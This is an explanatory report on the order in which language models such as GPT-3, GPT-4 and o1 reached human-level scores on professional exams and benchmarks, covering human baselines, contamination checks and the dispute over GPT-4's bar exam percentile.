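# The order in which frontier AI models reached human-level scores on professional exams and benchmarks

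## What counts as human level on an exam, and which models were tested

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Since 2020, developers and outside researchers have tested them on exams written for people, such as bar exams, medical licensing exams and programming contests. They have also used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI systems. The models reached human scores in some subjects before others.

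In March 2023, the results of OpenAI's model GPT-4 varied widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put it around the 90th percentile of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states, but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests and rates the people who enter them. GPT-4 did solve 67% of the short Python exercises in a benchmark called HumanEval. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) put a new model, o1, at the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests.

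### The models

A handful of models account for most of the scores worth comparing.

- GPT-3 dates from 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).
- GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT date from 2022. "GPT-3.5" is the name of a series: VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) covered one member, text-davinci-003, in the same week that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, on 30 November. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a GPT-3.5 model, so a "GPT-3.5" score can belong to either.
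- GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and GPT-4o in 2024.
- o1 appeared in a preview version on 12 September 2024, and o3 in 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.
- GPT-5 combines a fast model with a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) is dated 7 August.
- Gemini 3 is Google's. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025), in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, announced it on 18 November.
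- GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, recounts. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date that Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives.

These are release dates. The date a model "first passed" an exam is the date somebody tested it and published the result, and researchers often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) ranked the models in 12,668 papers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. For scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Many papers omit the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it; among the 746 usable papers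 that give one, the median gap is 3.52 points. Either way, models may have been able to pass an exam before the first published pass, even if earlier papers reported failures, because those papers may have tested weak models.

### Three kinds of training

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. For GPT-4, this text included public data, such as internet pages, and licensed data. OpenAI declined to give details of the dataset, so outsiders cannot look up how much law or programming it contained.

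Pretraining seems to have supplied most of GPT-4's ability on exams. In OpenAI's tests, the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections after pretraining and 74.0% after the later training. Scores on individual exams changed by more than that, with some rising and others falling. OpenAI did not compare written answers, because a model that has only been pretrained is bad at following instructions and the comparison would have been unfair.

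The later training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI (2022) described when it launched ChatGPT. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. This process optimises a prediction of human preference, so a reply that sounds right but is wrong can score well. OpenAI conceded that during this training "there's currently no source of truth".

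Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a test in place of human rankings. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a key (or, for code, runs it on test cases), and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Because no person has to read the attempts, a developer can train the model on an enormous number of problems, as long as a program can check the answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its own mistakes and to switch approach when stuck. Accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not specify what earned a reward, so it is a reasonable inference, but not a confirmed fact, that checkable answers drove o1's gains.

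### Four yardsticks

A claim of "human level" means little until it names the humans. Four reference points cover nearly all the published comparisons:

- The pass mark is the score that an exam body requires for a pass, whatever other candidates score.
- The median test-taker is the candidate in the middle of those who sat the exam, at the 50th percentile.
- The expert baseline is the score of specialists whom researchers recruited to take a benchmark in their own subject.
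- The top performer is the best human result, or one very near it, such as a contest winner's.

An invented professional exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60. The median candidate scores 66, a panel of experienced practitioners averages 80, and the best candidate of the year scores 97. A model that scores 70 passes and beats more than half the candidates, but it is ten points below the experts' average and 27 below the best candidate. If the exam body raises the pass mark to 75, a score of 70 fails but still beats the median candidate, so these standards for human level have no fixed order of difficulty.

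A percentile also depends on who took the test. Nearly everyone who sits a bar exam has been to law school, and even among them the choice of comparison group matters (GPT-4's 90th percentile is disputed for this reason). People on Codeforces enter programming contests for fun. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much broader reference group for tests of general cognitive ability: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults cannot program at all. GPT-4 would probably have beaten their median in both law and programming in 2023, which would have hidden the contrast between its bar exam and Codeforces results.

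Burnell and colleagues place systems along the full range of human scores, using the median and the 99th percentile as reference points. They avoid the sample maximum because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The top-performer standard has the same weakness, except in contests where the winner's score is public.

### How good the human numbers are

Exams have an advantage over benchmarks because thousands of motivated people take them under supervision, and the exam body often publishes the results. A benchmark has human scores only if somebody recruits people to take it.

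A human baseline can rest on one person's score or on an estimate. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human baselines from the literature, lists two for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and a computer science PhD student scored 40%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated the "expert" figure of 89.8%. GPT-3.5 (70.0%) and GPT-4 (86.4%) both scored between those two figures.

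Whether a model counts as human level on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, depends on the baseline. The Policy Lab's list has two expert baselines: 81.2% from the original GPQA study and 69.7% from the PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited. When OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark, o1 had scored 77.3%, which beat OpenAI's baseline but not the original study's.

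Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed this problem in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the Policy Lab, they concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and models. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite the same review for three faults: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already found no sound basis for claiming that language models outperformed people, or for claiming the opposite.

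The remedy is mostly better reporting of how the human baseline was collected. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, a developer states how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Few older baselines include all of this information. A lead of two or three points over an "expert baseline" is therefore weak evidence, but a rise from the bottom twentieth of a large field of contestants to the top fifth would be convincing despite almost any objection to the sampling.

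### Contamination

A score can also mislead if the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen easily because old exam papers are widely available online.

OpenAI checked for contamination in GPT-4's exams by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching the pretraining text for them, counting any match as contamination. It then recalculated each score without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two results. The contamination rate was 0% for both the bar exam and the Codeforces problems, so leaked questions do not appear to explain the gap between GPT-4's results on them. On the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, 39% of the questions matched, but removing them raised GPT-4's scaled score from 163 to 169. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which US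 high school students take for college credit, 92% of the questions matched, and GPT-4 still got one of its worst results.

The method misses reworded questions. It also compares only the questions, so a match does not show that the training text included the answer. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests that no developer could have trained on. Without those, the cleanest evidence comes from contests and exams whose questions were written after the model's training ended.

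### Three explanations and what they predict

Why might a model reach human scores in one subject years before another? There are three main candidates.

The first is data share, the fraction of the pretraining text that comes from a given subject or type of source. If data share sets the order, models should reach any given standard earlier in subjects with a lot of public text than in subjects with little. The order should also stay roughly the same when developers change only the later stages of training.

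Verifiability means how easily and reliably one can check an answer. It matters most once developers use such checks in training. So if this explanation is right, progress should speed up sharply from about the time of o1 in subjects with checkable answers, but not in subjects where quality is a matter of judgment.

Task format is the form of the question and answer. A candidate who picks one of four options gets about a quarter of them right by guessing, and never has to organise an argument or keep a long piece of work free of errors. A constructed response, which the candidate writes out, requires both and can't be guessed so easily. This suggests that models should reach human level on multiple-choice papers before written ones in every subject, even within the same exam. Burnell and colleagues note that quirks of format can raise or lower scores for people and AI systems alike.

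For many exams the predictions coincide, which makes those exams useless for choosing between them. A multiple-choice paper in a much-discussed subject should be early on grounds of both data and format. The informative cases are those where the explanations disagree:

| Case | Data share | Verifiability | Task format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest | Early, if code is plentiful in the text | Fast once training on checkable answers begins | Late |
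| Essay on literature | Early, if criticism is plentiful | Late | Late |
| Multiple-choice and written papers on the same subject | Same time | Multiple-choice first, if training uses answer keys | Multiple-choice first |

Format and verifiability are hard to separate in the last row, because multiple-choice answers are also the easiest to check. Programming contests separate them better, because a program is a constructed response that a computer can mark in seconds.

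## The exams of 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

### GPT-3 and the 57 subjects

GPT-3 fell far short of professional standards, by much more in some subjects than in others. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested it on MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice benchmark they introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

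Students had gathered the 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Before each question, Hendrycks and colleagues included up to five solved examples from the same subject in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, had used the same method, called few-shot prompting, which does not change the model's parameters. The researchers then compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model could not work through the question before answering.

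Versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would get. Only the full version, with 175 billion, did clearly better.

GPT-3's best subject was US Foreign Policy (69%) and its worst was College Chemistry (26%). Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It did better on College Medicine (47.4%) and College Mathematics (35.0%) than on Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), which students learn first. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it picked up facts more readily than procedures. It could spell out PEMDAS, the American mnemonic for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Having to answer immediately, without writing down the steps, probably made multi-step arithmetic harder.

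Law doesn't fit this account, because it is a verbal subject with an enormous literature, but GPT-3 scored close to chance on Professional Law. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to do better by training a much smaller model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it reached 32.8%. When they first gave it further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, it reached 36.1%. A gain of 3.3 points from that much legal text counts slightly against the idea that a subject's share of the training data decides everything. The evidence is weak because RoBERTa had 125 million parameters, and even a version of GPT-3 a hundred times that size scored at chance.

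Training on question answering also seems to have helped. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU and beat GPT-3, which was 16 times its size. GPT-3 may therefore have contained the information needed to answer some of the questions it got wrong.

GPT-3 beat the crowd workers, who scored 34.5%, but it fell short of the "expert" figure of 89.8% by a wide margin, and in every subject. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that figure without recruiting specialists. They used the 95th-percentile score of people who took the real exams (about 87% for US medical licensing) and made an educated guess where there was no such score. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate for top performers than to an expert baseline.

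### A survey of 1,149 certifications

In *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,149 professional certifications, most of them in computing. They set the pass mark at 70%, and GPT-3 passed 39% of the certifications without any preparation.

Noever and Ciolino's chart shows a score of 70% or more on 435 of the roughly 1,100 practice exams in the collection, or about 39%. That figure is probably for GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-3, because in their score sheet GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches 70% on about 435 exams and GPT-3 does so on clearly fewer.

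A bigger problem is the size of the exams. The practice exams have 5,197 questions between them, or fewer than five each, and most of the scores are multiples of 25%, which points to four questions. Passing then means getting three out of four. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the field. Its chance of passing a four-question exam is

4 × 0.55³ × 0.45 + 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.39.

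So a model with the same middling knowledge of every profession would also pass 39% of the exams. Its passes and failures would look like strengths and weaknesses but would be due entirely to luck. The survey gives a fair idea of average performance in 2023, but it can't show the order in which models passed the certifications.

The questions also differ from the real exams. They are all multiple choice. Most come from the practice-question website ExamTopics, and 49 of the tests are synthetic. Noever and Ciolino emphasized GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100% score on the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a qualification for people who test computer security by attacking systems. In the real OSCP exam, candidates spend most of a day breaking into machines on a test network, then write a report explaining how. The Linux Foundation's exam for system administrators, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo also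 scored 100%, has candidates configure a working system from the command line. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly has shown some of the knowledge these candidates need, but it hasn't done the practical work that the real exams require.

Some low scores are also doubtful. Noever and Ciolino themselves suspected that ambiguous prompts caused the poor results on writing and Python, since these models could clearly do both.

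In *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave 100 of the questions to two groups of people for comparison. A dozen colleagues averaged 73.7%, which would only just have been a pass, and 25 online workers, who were paid two dollars each, averaged 43.4%. Individual scores ranged from 23 to 92. Neither group was made up of certificate holders, so there is no expert baseline here either.

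### OpenAI's exam table

The best evidence from these years is the table of exam results that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same exams and, for most of them, estimated each score's percentile among human test-takers. The table below sorts a selection of these exams by how the scores changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Percentiles are in brackets, and the last column gives the share of questions that OpenAI found in GPT-4's pretraining text. Advanced Placement (AP) exams are scored from 1 to 5.

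| Group | Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Questions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already high | AP Art History | 5 (86–100) | 5 (86–100) | 17% |
| | AP Psychology | 5 (83–100) | 5 (83–100) | 11% |
| | AP Environmental Science | 5 (91–100) | 5 (91–100) | 4% |
| | AP US History | 4 (74–89) | 5 (89–100) | 73% |
| | SAT reading and writing | 670 of 800 (87) | 710 of 800 (93) | 12% |
| Raised sharply | AP Macroeconomics | 2 (33–48) | 5 (84–100) | 9% |
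| | AP Statistics | 3 (40–63) | 5 (85–100) | 13% |
| | AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7) | 4 (43–59) | 3% |
| | US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31–33) | 87 of 150 (99–100) | 3% |
| | Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10) | 298 of 400 (90) | 0% |
| | Certified Sommelier, theory | 58% | 86% | 9% |
| | Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% | 4% |
| Still low | AP English Literature | 2 (8–22) | 2 (8–22) | 92% |
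| | AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10–19) | 30 of 150 (6–12) | 4% |
| | Leetcode, hard programming exercises | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 | 0% |
| | Codeforces | below 5 | below 5 | 0% |

OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 exams. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was clearly above the median test-taker in 12 of them, and GPT-4 in 20. By that measure, GPT-3.5 had already reached human level in nearly half the exams, mostly in history, government, psychology and art, subjects where wide reading helps.

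Many of the exams that moved most between the two models involve calculation, the area where GPT-3 had been weakest on MMLU. Besides economics, statistics and calculus, GPT-4 went from the 25th to the 80th percentile on the quantitative part of the GRE, the US admission test for graduate schools. But calculation can't be the whole story, because the bar exam and the wine exams have very little of it. (The bar percentile did not survive later reanalysis, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts.)

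The three sommelier papers cover the same subject in the same format at increasing difficulty. GPT-3.5 scored 80%, 58% and 46% on the introductory, certified and advanced papers. GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%, so its advantage grew from 12 points to 28 and then 31. This may be because the harder papers test facts that appear less often in the pretraining text, and a stronger model retains more of them. If so, the effect of data share depends on how often each fact appears, and an average over a whole subject would miss some of it. These papers test only theory, whereas certification also requires tasting wine.

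A jump on a single exam can also be partly luck. GPT-3.5 got a 4 on AP Microeconomics but a 2 on AP Macroeconomics, although students often take the two subjects in the same year from the same teacher. OpenAI's version of each exam had 30 multiple-choice questions and three written ones, so a few answers could change the grade.

The last group of exams is more varied. It includes programming, contest mathematics and essays on literature, and GPT-4 did not get near the median test-taker in any of them. *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023), published in the week of the release, highlighted the lack of progress on writing tests and quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, who took the results to show a model "incapable of abstract creativity". That claim goes well beyond the evidence. GPT-4 got full marks on the written part of AP Art History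 and 95% on the written part of AP US History, and OpenAI used experienced essay graders for those exams too.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used the most recent publicly available official past papers it could find, or practice exams from commercial study books for 2022 and 2023. The bar exam alone was run by outside collaborators, from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre.

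For multiple-choice sections, the prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, each with a written explanation. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. GPT-3 answered MMLU questions without first writing an explanation, so part of the gap between its failures in 2020 and GPT-4's successes in 2023 comes from how researchers asked the questions. OpenAI obtained most of these exams in pairs. It tested its prompts on one exam and ran the other only once, for the final score, which guards against tuning the method to raise that score. It had no second exam for the biology olympiad, so it made a best guess at the method.

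OpenAI took less care with the written questions. It gave the model each one as a plain instruction. Because expert grading is slow, it took only one answer per question, sampled with some randomness, and did not experiment with the wording. For essays, it included one high-scoring GRE essay in the prompt as an example, to keep the model from being unnaturally brief. One or two outside contractors with experience grading such essays marked the results. OpenAI marked the other written answers on their technical content, following the official rubrics.

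Many exams include pictures, and GPT-3.5 could only read text. In multiple-choice sections, its prompt had a meaningless filename in place of each picture, and on AP Statistics it often replied that it could not answer without the graph. Its scores are therefore a lower limit. OpenAI also ran GPT-4 without images. It still got a 5 on AP Macroeconomics and AP Statistics, so better reading of graphs does not explain its improvement over GPT-3.5 on those exams. On AP Microeconomics and AP US History it dropped to a 4, the same as GPT-3.5, so the whole improvement in grade on those two exams depended on the pictures. For written questions, staff described the pictures in words for every model, which human candidates do not get.

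On 12 of the 15 AP exams, GPT-4 earned a larger share of the points in the multiple-choice section than in the written one. The difference was often slight, but it was large in Microeconomics (90% against 45%). GPT-4 did better in the written section in Art History, Statistics and Physics 2. These results are only limited evidence that written answers were a particular weakness of GPT-4, because OpenAI had no human scores for the separate sections, and students may lose just as many points when they have to write.

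### From points to percentiles

OpenAI combined each exam's sections into one score using the best public approximation of the exam's formula. For the GRE, it multiplied the fraction of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 33 right out of 40 became 163. For AP exams, it used a study website's score calculators, which were based on official point values from 2019 and 2020. It then looked up each score's percentile in the latest published distribution of human scores.

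AP percentiles are coarse because the exams have only five possible grades. About 15% of students get a 5 in Biology, so a 5 there means somewhere between the 85th and the 100th percentile. OpenAI plotted the lower end of each range, so even a perfect Biology paper would appear at the 85th percentile. This is conservative, as OpenAI said, but it makes comparisons between subjects misleading. GPT-4 earned 97% of the multiple-choice points and 85% of the written points in Biology, compared with 71% and 70% in Environmental Science. It got a 5 in both, but the chart puts Environmental Science at the 91st percentile and Biology at the 85th, because fewer students get a 5 in Environmental Science.

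The same grade can also mean different things in different subjects. GPT-4's 4 in Chemistry put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles, while its 4 in Calculus BC put it between the 43rd and 59th, so its calculus grade doesn't show whether it had reached the median test-taker. Around 41% of the students who take Calculus BC get a 5, presumably because few people choose the harder calculus course unless they are good at mathematics. The safest way to use the AP results to order subjects is to compare the two models on one exam and ignore small differences between exams.

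### Questions that GPT-4 had already seen

The share of questions that OpenAI found in the training text, given in the last column of the table, ranges from none of the programming problems to nearly all of AP English Literature. OpenAI also found both GRE essay questions there. The exams with many matches were not the ones where GPT-4 did well, as they should have been if leaked questions determined the order. GPT-4 did very well on the biology olympiad, where OpenAI found only 3% of the questions, and badly on English Literature.

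OpenAI also compared the matched and unmatched questions within each exam. In AP US History, GPT-4 got 94% of the matched multiple-choice questions right and 100% of the others. On the quantitative GRE, it got 71% of the matched questions right and 88% of the others. It did better on the matched questions in some exams, such as Macroeconomics (100% against 73%), but that exam had only four of them. Across all the exams, the differences were usually small, and GPT-4 did better on the matched questions about as often as it did worse. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results.

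That seems right for the broad pattern, with some reservations about individual exams. The search covered only pretraining text, and OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset it used for later training. The search also could not catch the many web pages that explain old questions from popular exams in different words. Familiarity with old questions is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of the subject, both for a model and for a student who has done every past paper.

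To give GPT-4 an advantage in mathematics, OpenAI mixed practice problems from the MATH and GSM-8K benchmarks into its pretraining text. These problems made up a tiny fraction of that text. GPT-4 solved 92% of the test questions in GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems, but still did worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10.

### The same exams before the later training

GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice sections barely changed after RLHF, but its scores on some individual exams changed a lot. It gained 13 points on AP Chemistry, 12 on the AMC 12 math contest and 10 on the quantitative GRE. It lost 13 points on AP Microeconomics, 9 on AP Calculus BC and 7 on the SAT writing questions.

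Most of these gains and losses could be noise. The loss in Microeconomics is four questions out of 30. The Chemistry section had 60 questions, so the score of a model that gets about 65% right has a standard error of about 6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of 13. The gains and losses also don't follow a pattern by subject, since RLHF seems to have helped with chemistry and hurt with calculus.

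So the order of the multiple-choice exams in 2023 was mostly in place by the end of pretraining. This counts against verifiability as an explanation of that order, because pretraining rewards predicting text and involves no checking of answers. Data share remains a candidate, along with model size, which had accounted for GPT-3's gains. The finding also fits the results on the AMC 10, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both struggled and RLHF changed GPT-4's score from 28% to 24%.

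However, the comparison covers only RLHF, which pushed GPT-4 towards replies that people preferred. People rarely prefer a reply because it correctly solves a contest problem they couldn't solve themselves. The 2023 results therefore leave open whether other kinds of training after pretraining could change a model's exam scores.

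## Licensing exams in law and medicine

GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam got more publicity than any other result in OpenAI's table, but other researchers have since disputed it. GPT-4 passed the exam, but its percentile depends on which candidates it is compared with and who marked its essays.

### The Uniform Bar Exam

The Uniform Bar Exam lasts 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays (120 points) and two practical tasks (80 points), in which candidates get a case file and a small library of legal sources and write something like a memo from those materials alone. A strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. States set their own pass marks, between 260 and 273, and a score of 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of them.

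*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT on every part of the exam. OpenAI's table lists the ChatGPT version's total score of 213 under GPT-3.5.

| Part | Points available | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Essays | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| Practical tasks | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

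ChatGPT would have failed the Uniform Bar Exam in every state that uses it, and GPT-4 would have passed in all of them. OpenAI reports a total of 298 for GPT-4, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half. That is one point above the average of 297 over all prompts, probably because OpenAI used the score from the best prompt, which a footnote in Katz and colleagues' March 2023 draft gives as 298.

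On the multiple-choice paper, GPT-3 got 34.2% of the questions right, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. People average about 68%, according to the examiners' practice platform. GPT-4 did best in contracts (88.1%) and evidence (85.2%). It fell slightly below the human average in torts and constitutional law, even though constitutional law probably gets more public discussion than any other branch of American law. With fewer than 30 questions per subject, gaps of a few points could easily be luck.

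For the written half of the bar exam, Katz and colleagues used questions from the July 2022 exam but made them a little easier by giving GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, reworded as a complete sentence. They did this because it produced more detailed answers. Human candidates see the whole question at once and must divide their half hour among its parts. The practical tasks were each more than 5,000 tokens long, which exceeded the public version of ChatGPT's limit of 4,096, so OpenAI supplied a version with a higher limit.

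### Which candidates did GPT-4 beat?

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it. Katz and colleagues' draft mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, based on a chart "from a recent exam administration". The chart was for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

Eric Martínez argued in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023) that February examinees are a poor comparison group for GPT-4. Most people take the exam in July, and those who fail try again in February, so a typical February group consists mostly of repeaters. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. Repeaters score much lower, so comparing GPT-4 with them inflates its percentile. Reuters reported recent Illinois pass rates of 43% in February and 68% in July. On the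 state's latest July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, who score 16 points lower on average than first-time takers on the multiple-choice section. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-time takers alone. If first-time takers' scores are normally distributed, the estimate requires only their mean and standard deviation.

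The official mean score on the multiple-choice half is 143.8 points. The examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean and spread, so the mean total should be twice 143.8, or 287.6.

Nobody publishes the standard deviation of the total, but one can work it out from a pass rate. Let x be the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the point on a standard normal curve with the same share of people below it as the share who fail. Then

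σ = (x − μ) / z

Martínez used New York, where the pass mark is 266. If 26% of first-time takers fail there, roughly the rate his results imply, the pass mark has a z-score of −0.64. With a mean of 287.6, the standard deviation is then (266 − 287.6) / −0.64 ≈ 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 10.4 / 34 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 62% of first-time takers.

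The calculation for each half works the same way, using a standard deviation from published July scores (about 18 points fits his results). GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice, well above the mean of 143.8, and 140 on the written half, slightly below it.

| Comparison group | Total | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| All February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
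| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom row has two figures for the total because the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile and its results section gives the 45th. The 45th fits the other numbers. With a mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 34, about 30% of first-time takers fall below the passing score of 270 and 62% fall below GPT-4's score of 298. GPT-4 therefore outscores 32 of every 70 who pass, or about 45%. The 48th may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data.

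GPT-4's 15th-percentile result on written work is a rough estimate. No essay scores are published for people who passed, so Martínez left out everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270. But some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice scores, as GPT-4 did. Including them would raise GPT-4 by a few percentile points, though probably not out of the bottom fifth.

GPT-4 passed comfortably and beat the median test-taker on the exam as a whole, but on the written half it beat the median only among February test-takers. Compared with people who passed, who represent new lawyers, it scored a little below the median. GPT-3.5's percentile also drops, from OpenAI's figure of 10th to about 2nd among first-time takers, so the improvement between the two models is still very large.

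Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. The model scored 70.9% when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included several worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

### The marks for GPT-4's essays

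Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers by comparing them with "representative good answers", which were written by candidates who passed and published by Maryland's bar examiners. They gave GPT-4's essays an average of 4.2 out of 6, with scores ranging from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. Its worst mistakes included misanalyzing the Rule Against Perpetuities, a rule about future ownership of property that law students also find difficult.

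Martínez had several objections to this procedure. Official graders work from a detailed point sheet for each question, and the paper mentions no rubric. Nobody knows what scores the Maryland answers received, so matching one does not show what mark an essay would get. Official graders also get training and first mark 30 essays blind to make sure they agree with one another. The two authors were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar exam grading and knew they were marking a model's essays.

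The written points also seem to be a simple percentage conversion of the marks. GPT-4's marks of 4.2 out of 6 are 70% of the maximum, and its written score of 140 is 70% of the 200 points available. ChatGPT's marks convert in the same way. On the real exam, examiners scale written marks to the multiple-choice scores, so the points for a 4.2 depend on how well the other candidates wrote. GPT-4's true written score could therefore be higher or lower than 140. This weakens Martínez's 42nd percentile as much as OpenAI's 90th, because both rely on the 140.

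In a partial reply in the final version of the paper, Katz and coauthors wrote that they had debated each mark and tried to err on the low side, and that colleagues who looked at selected answers marked them the same or higher. (The final version calls these answers "selected samples", where the draft had said "blinded samples".) They conceded that they could not reproduce the official grading and invited readers to judge the answers, which are online.

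Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile estimate and considered it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, who may have been better prepared. Even if they are right, this does not address the main objection, that most February candidates had already failed the exam once.

GPT-4's pass looks safe despite the dispute over its essays, but any claim about how well it wrote compared with law graduates is weak. If it deserved nine points fewer on the written half, it would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers on that half, and to about the middle of the field overall. To fail at a pass mark of 270, it would have to lose more than 28 of its 140 written points, which would put its writing in roughly the bottom 4%.

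### The LSAT and law school exams

The LSAT, used for law school admission, tests reading and reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 149, around the 40th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 163, around the 88th. GPT-3.5 was therefore close to the median on the LSAT but near the bottom on the bar exam, partly because the bar exam compared it with people who had spent three years studying law. The bar exam also includes essays, whereas OpenAI's LSAT score comes from multiple-choice questions alone.

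When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model answered more than 95% of LSAT questions correctly, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o. These percentages are not directly comparable with GPT-4's scaled score of 163, but a human who misses one question in 20 usually scores in the top few percent. The LSAT is purely verbal and has an answer key, so the verifiability explanation predicts a large jump on it with the first reasoning model.

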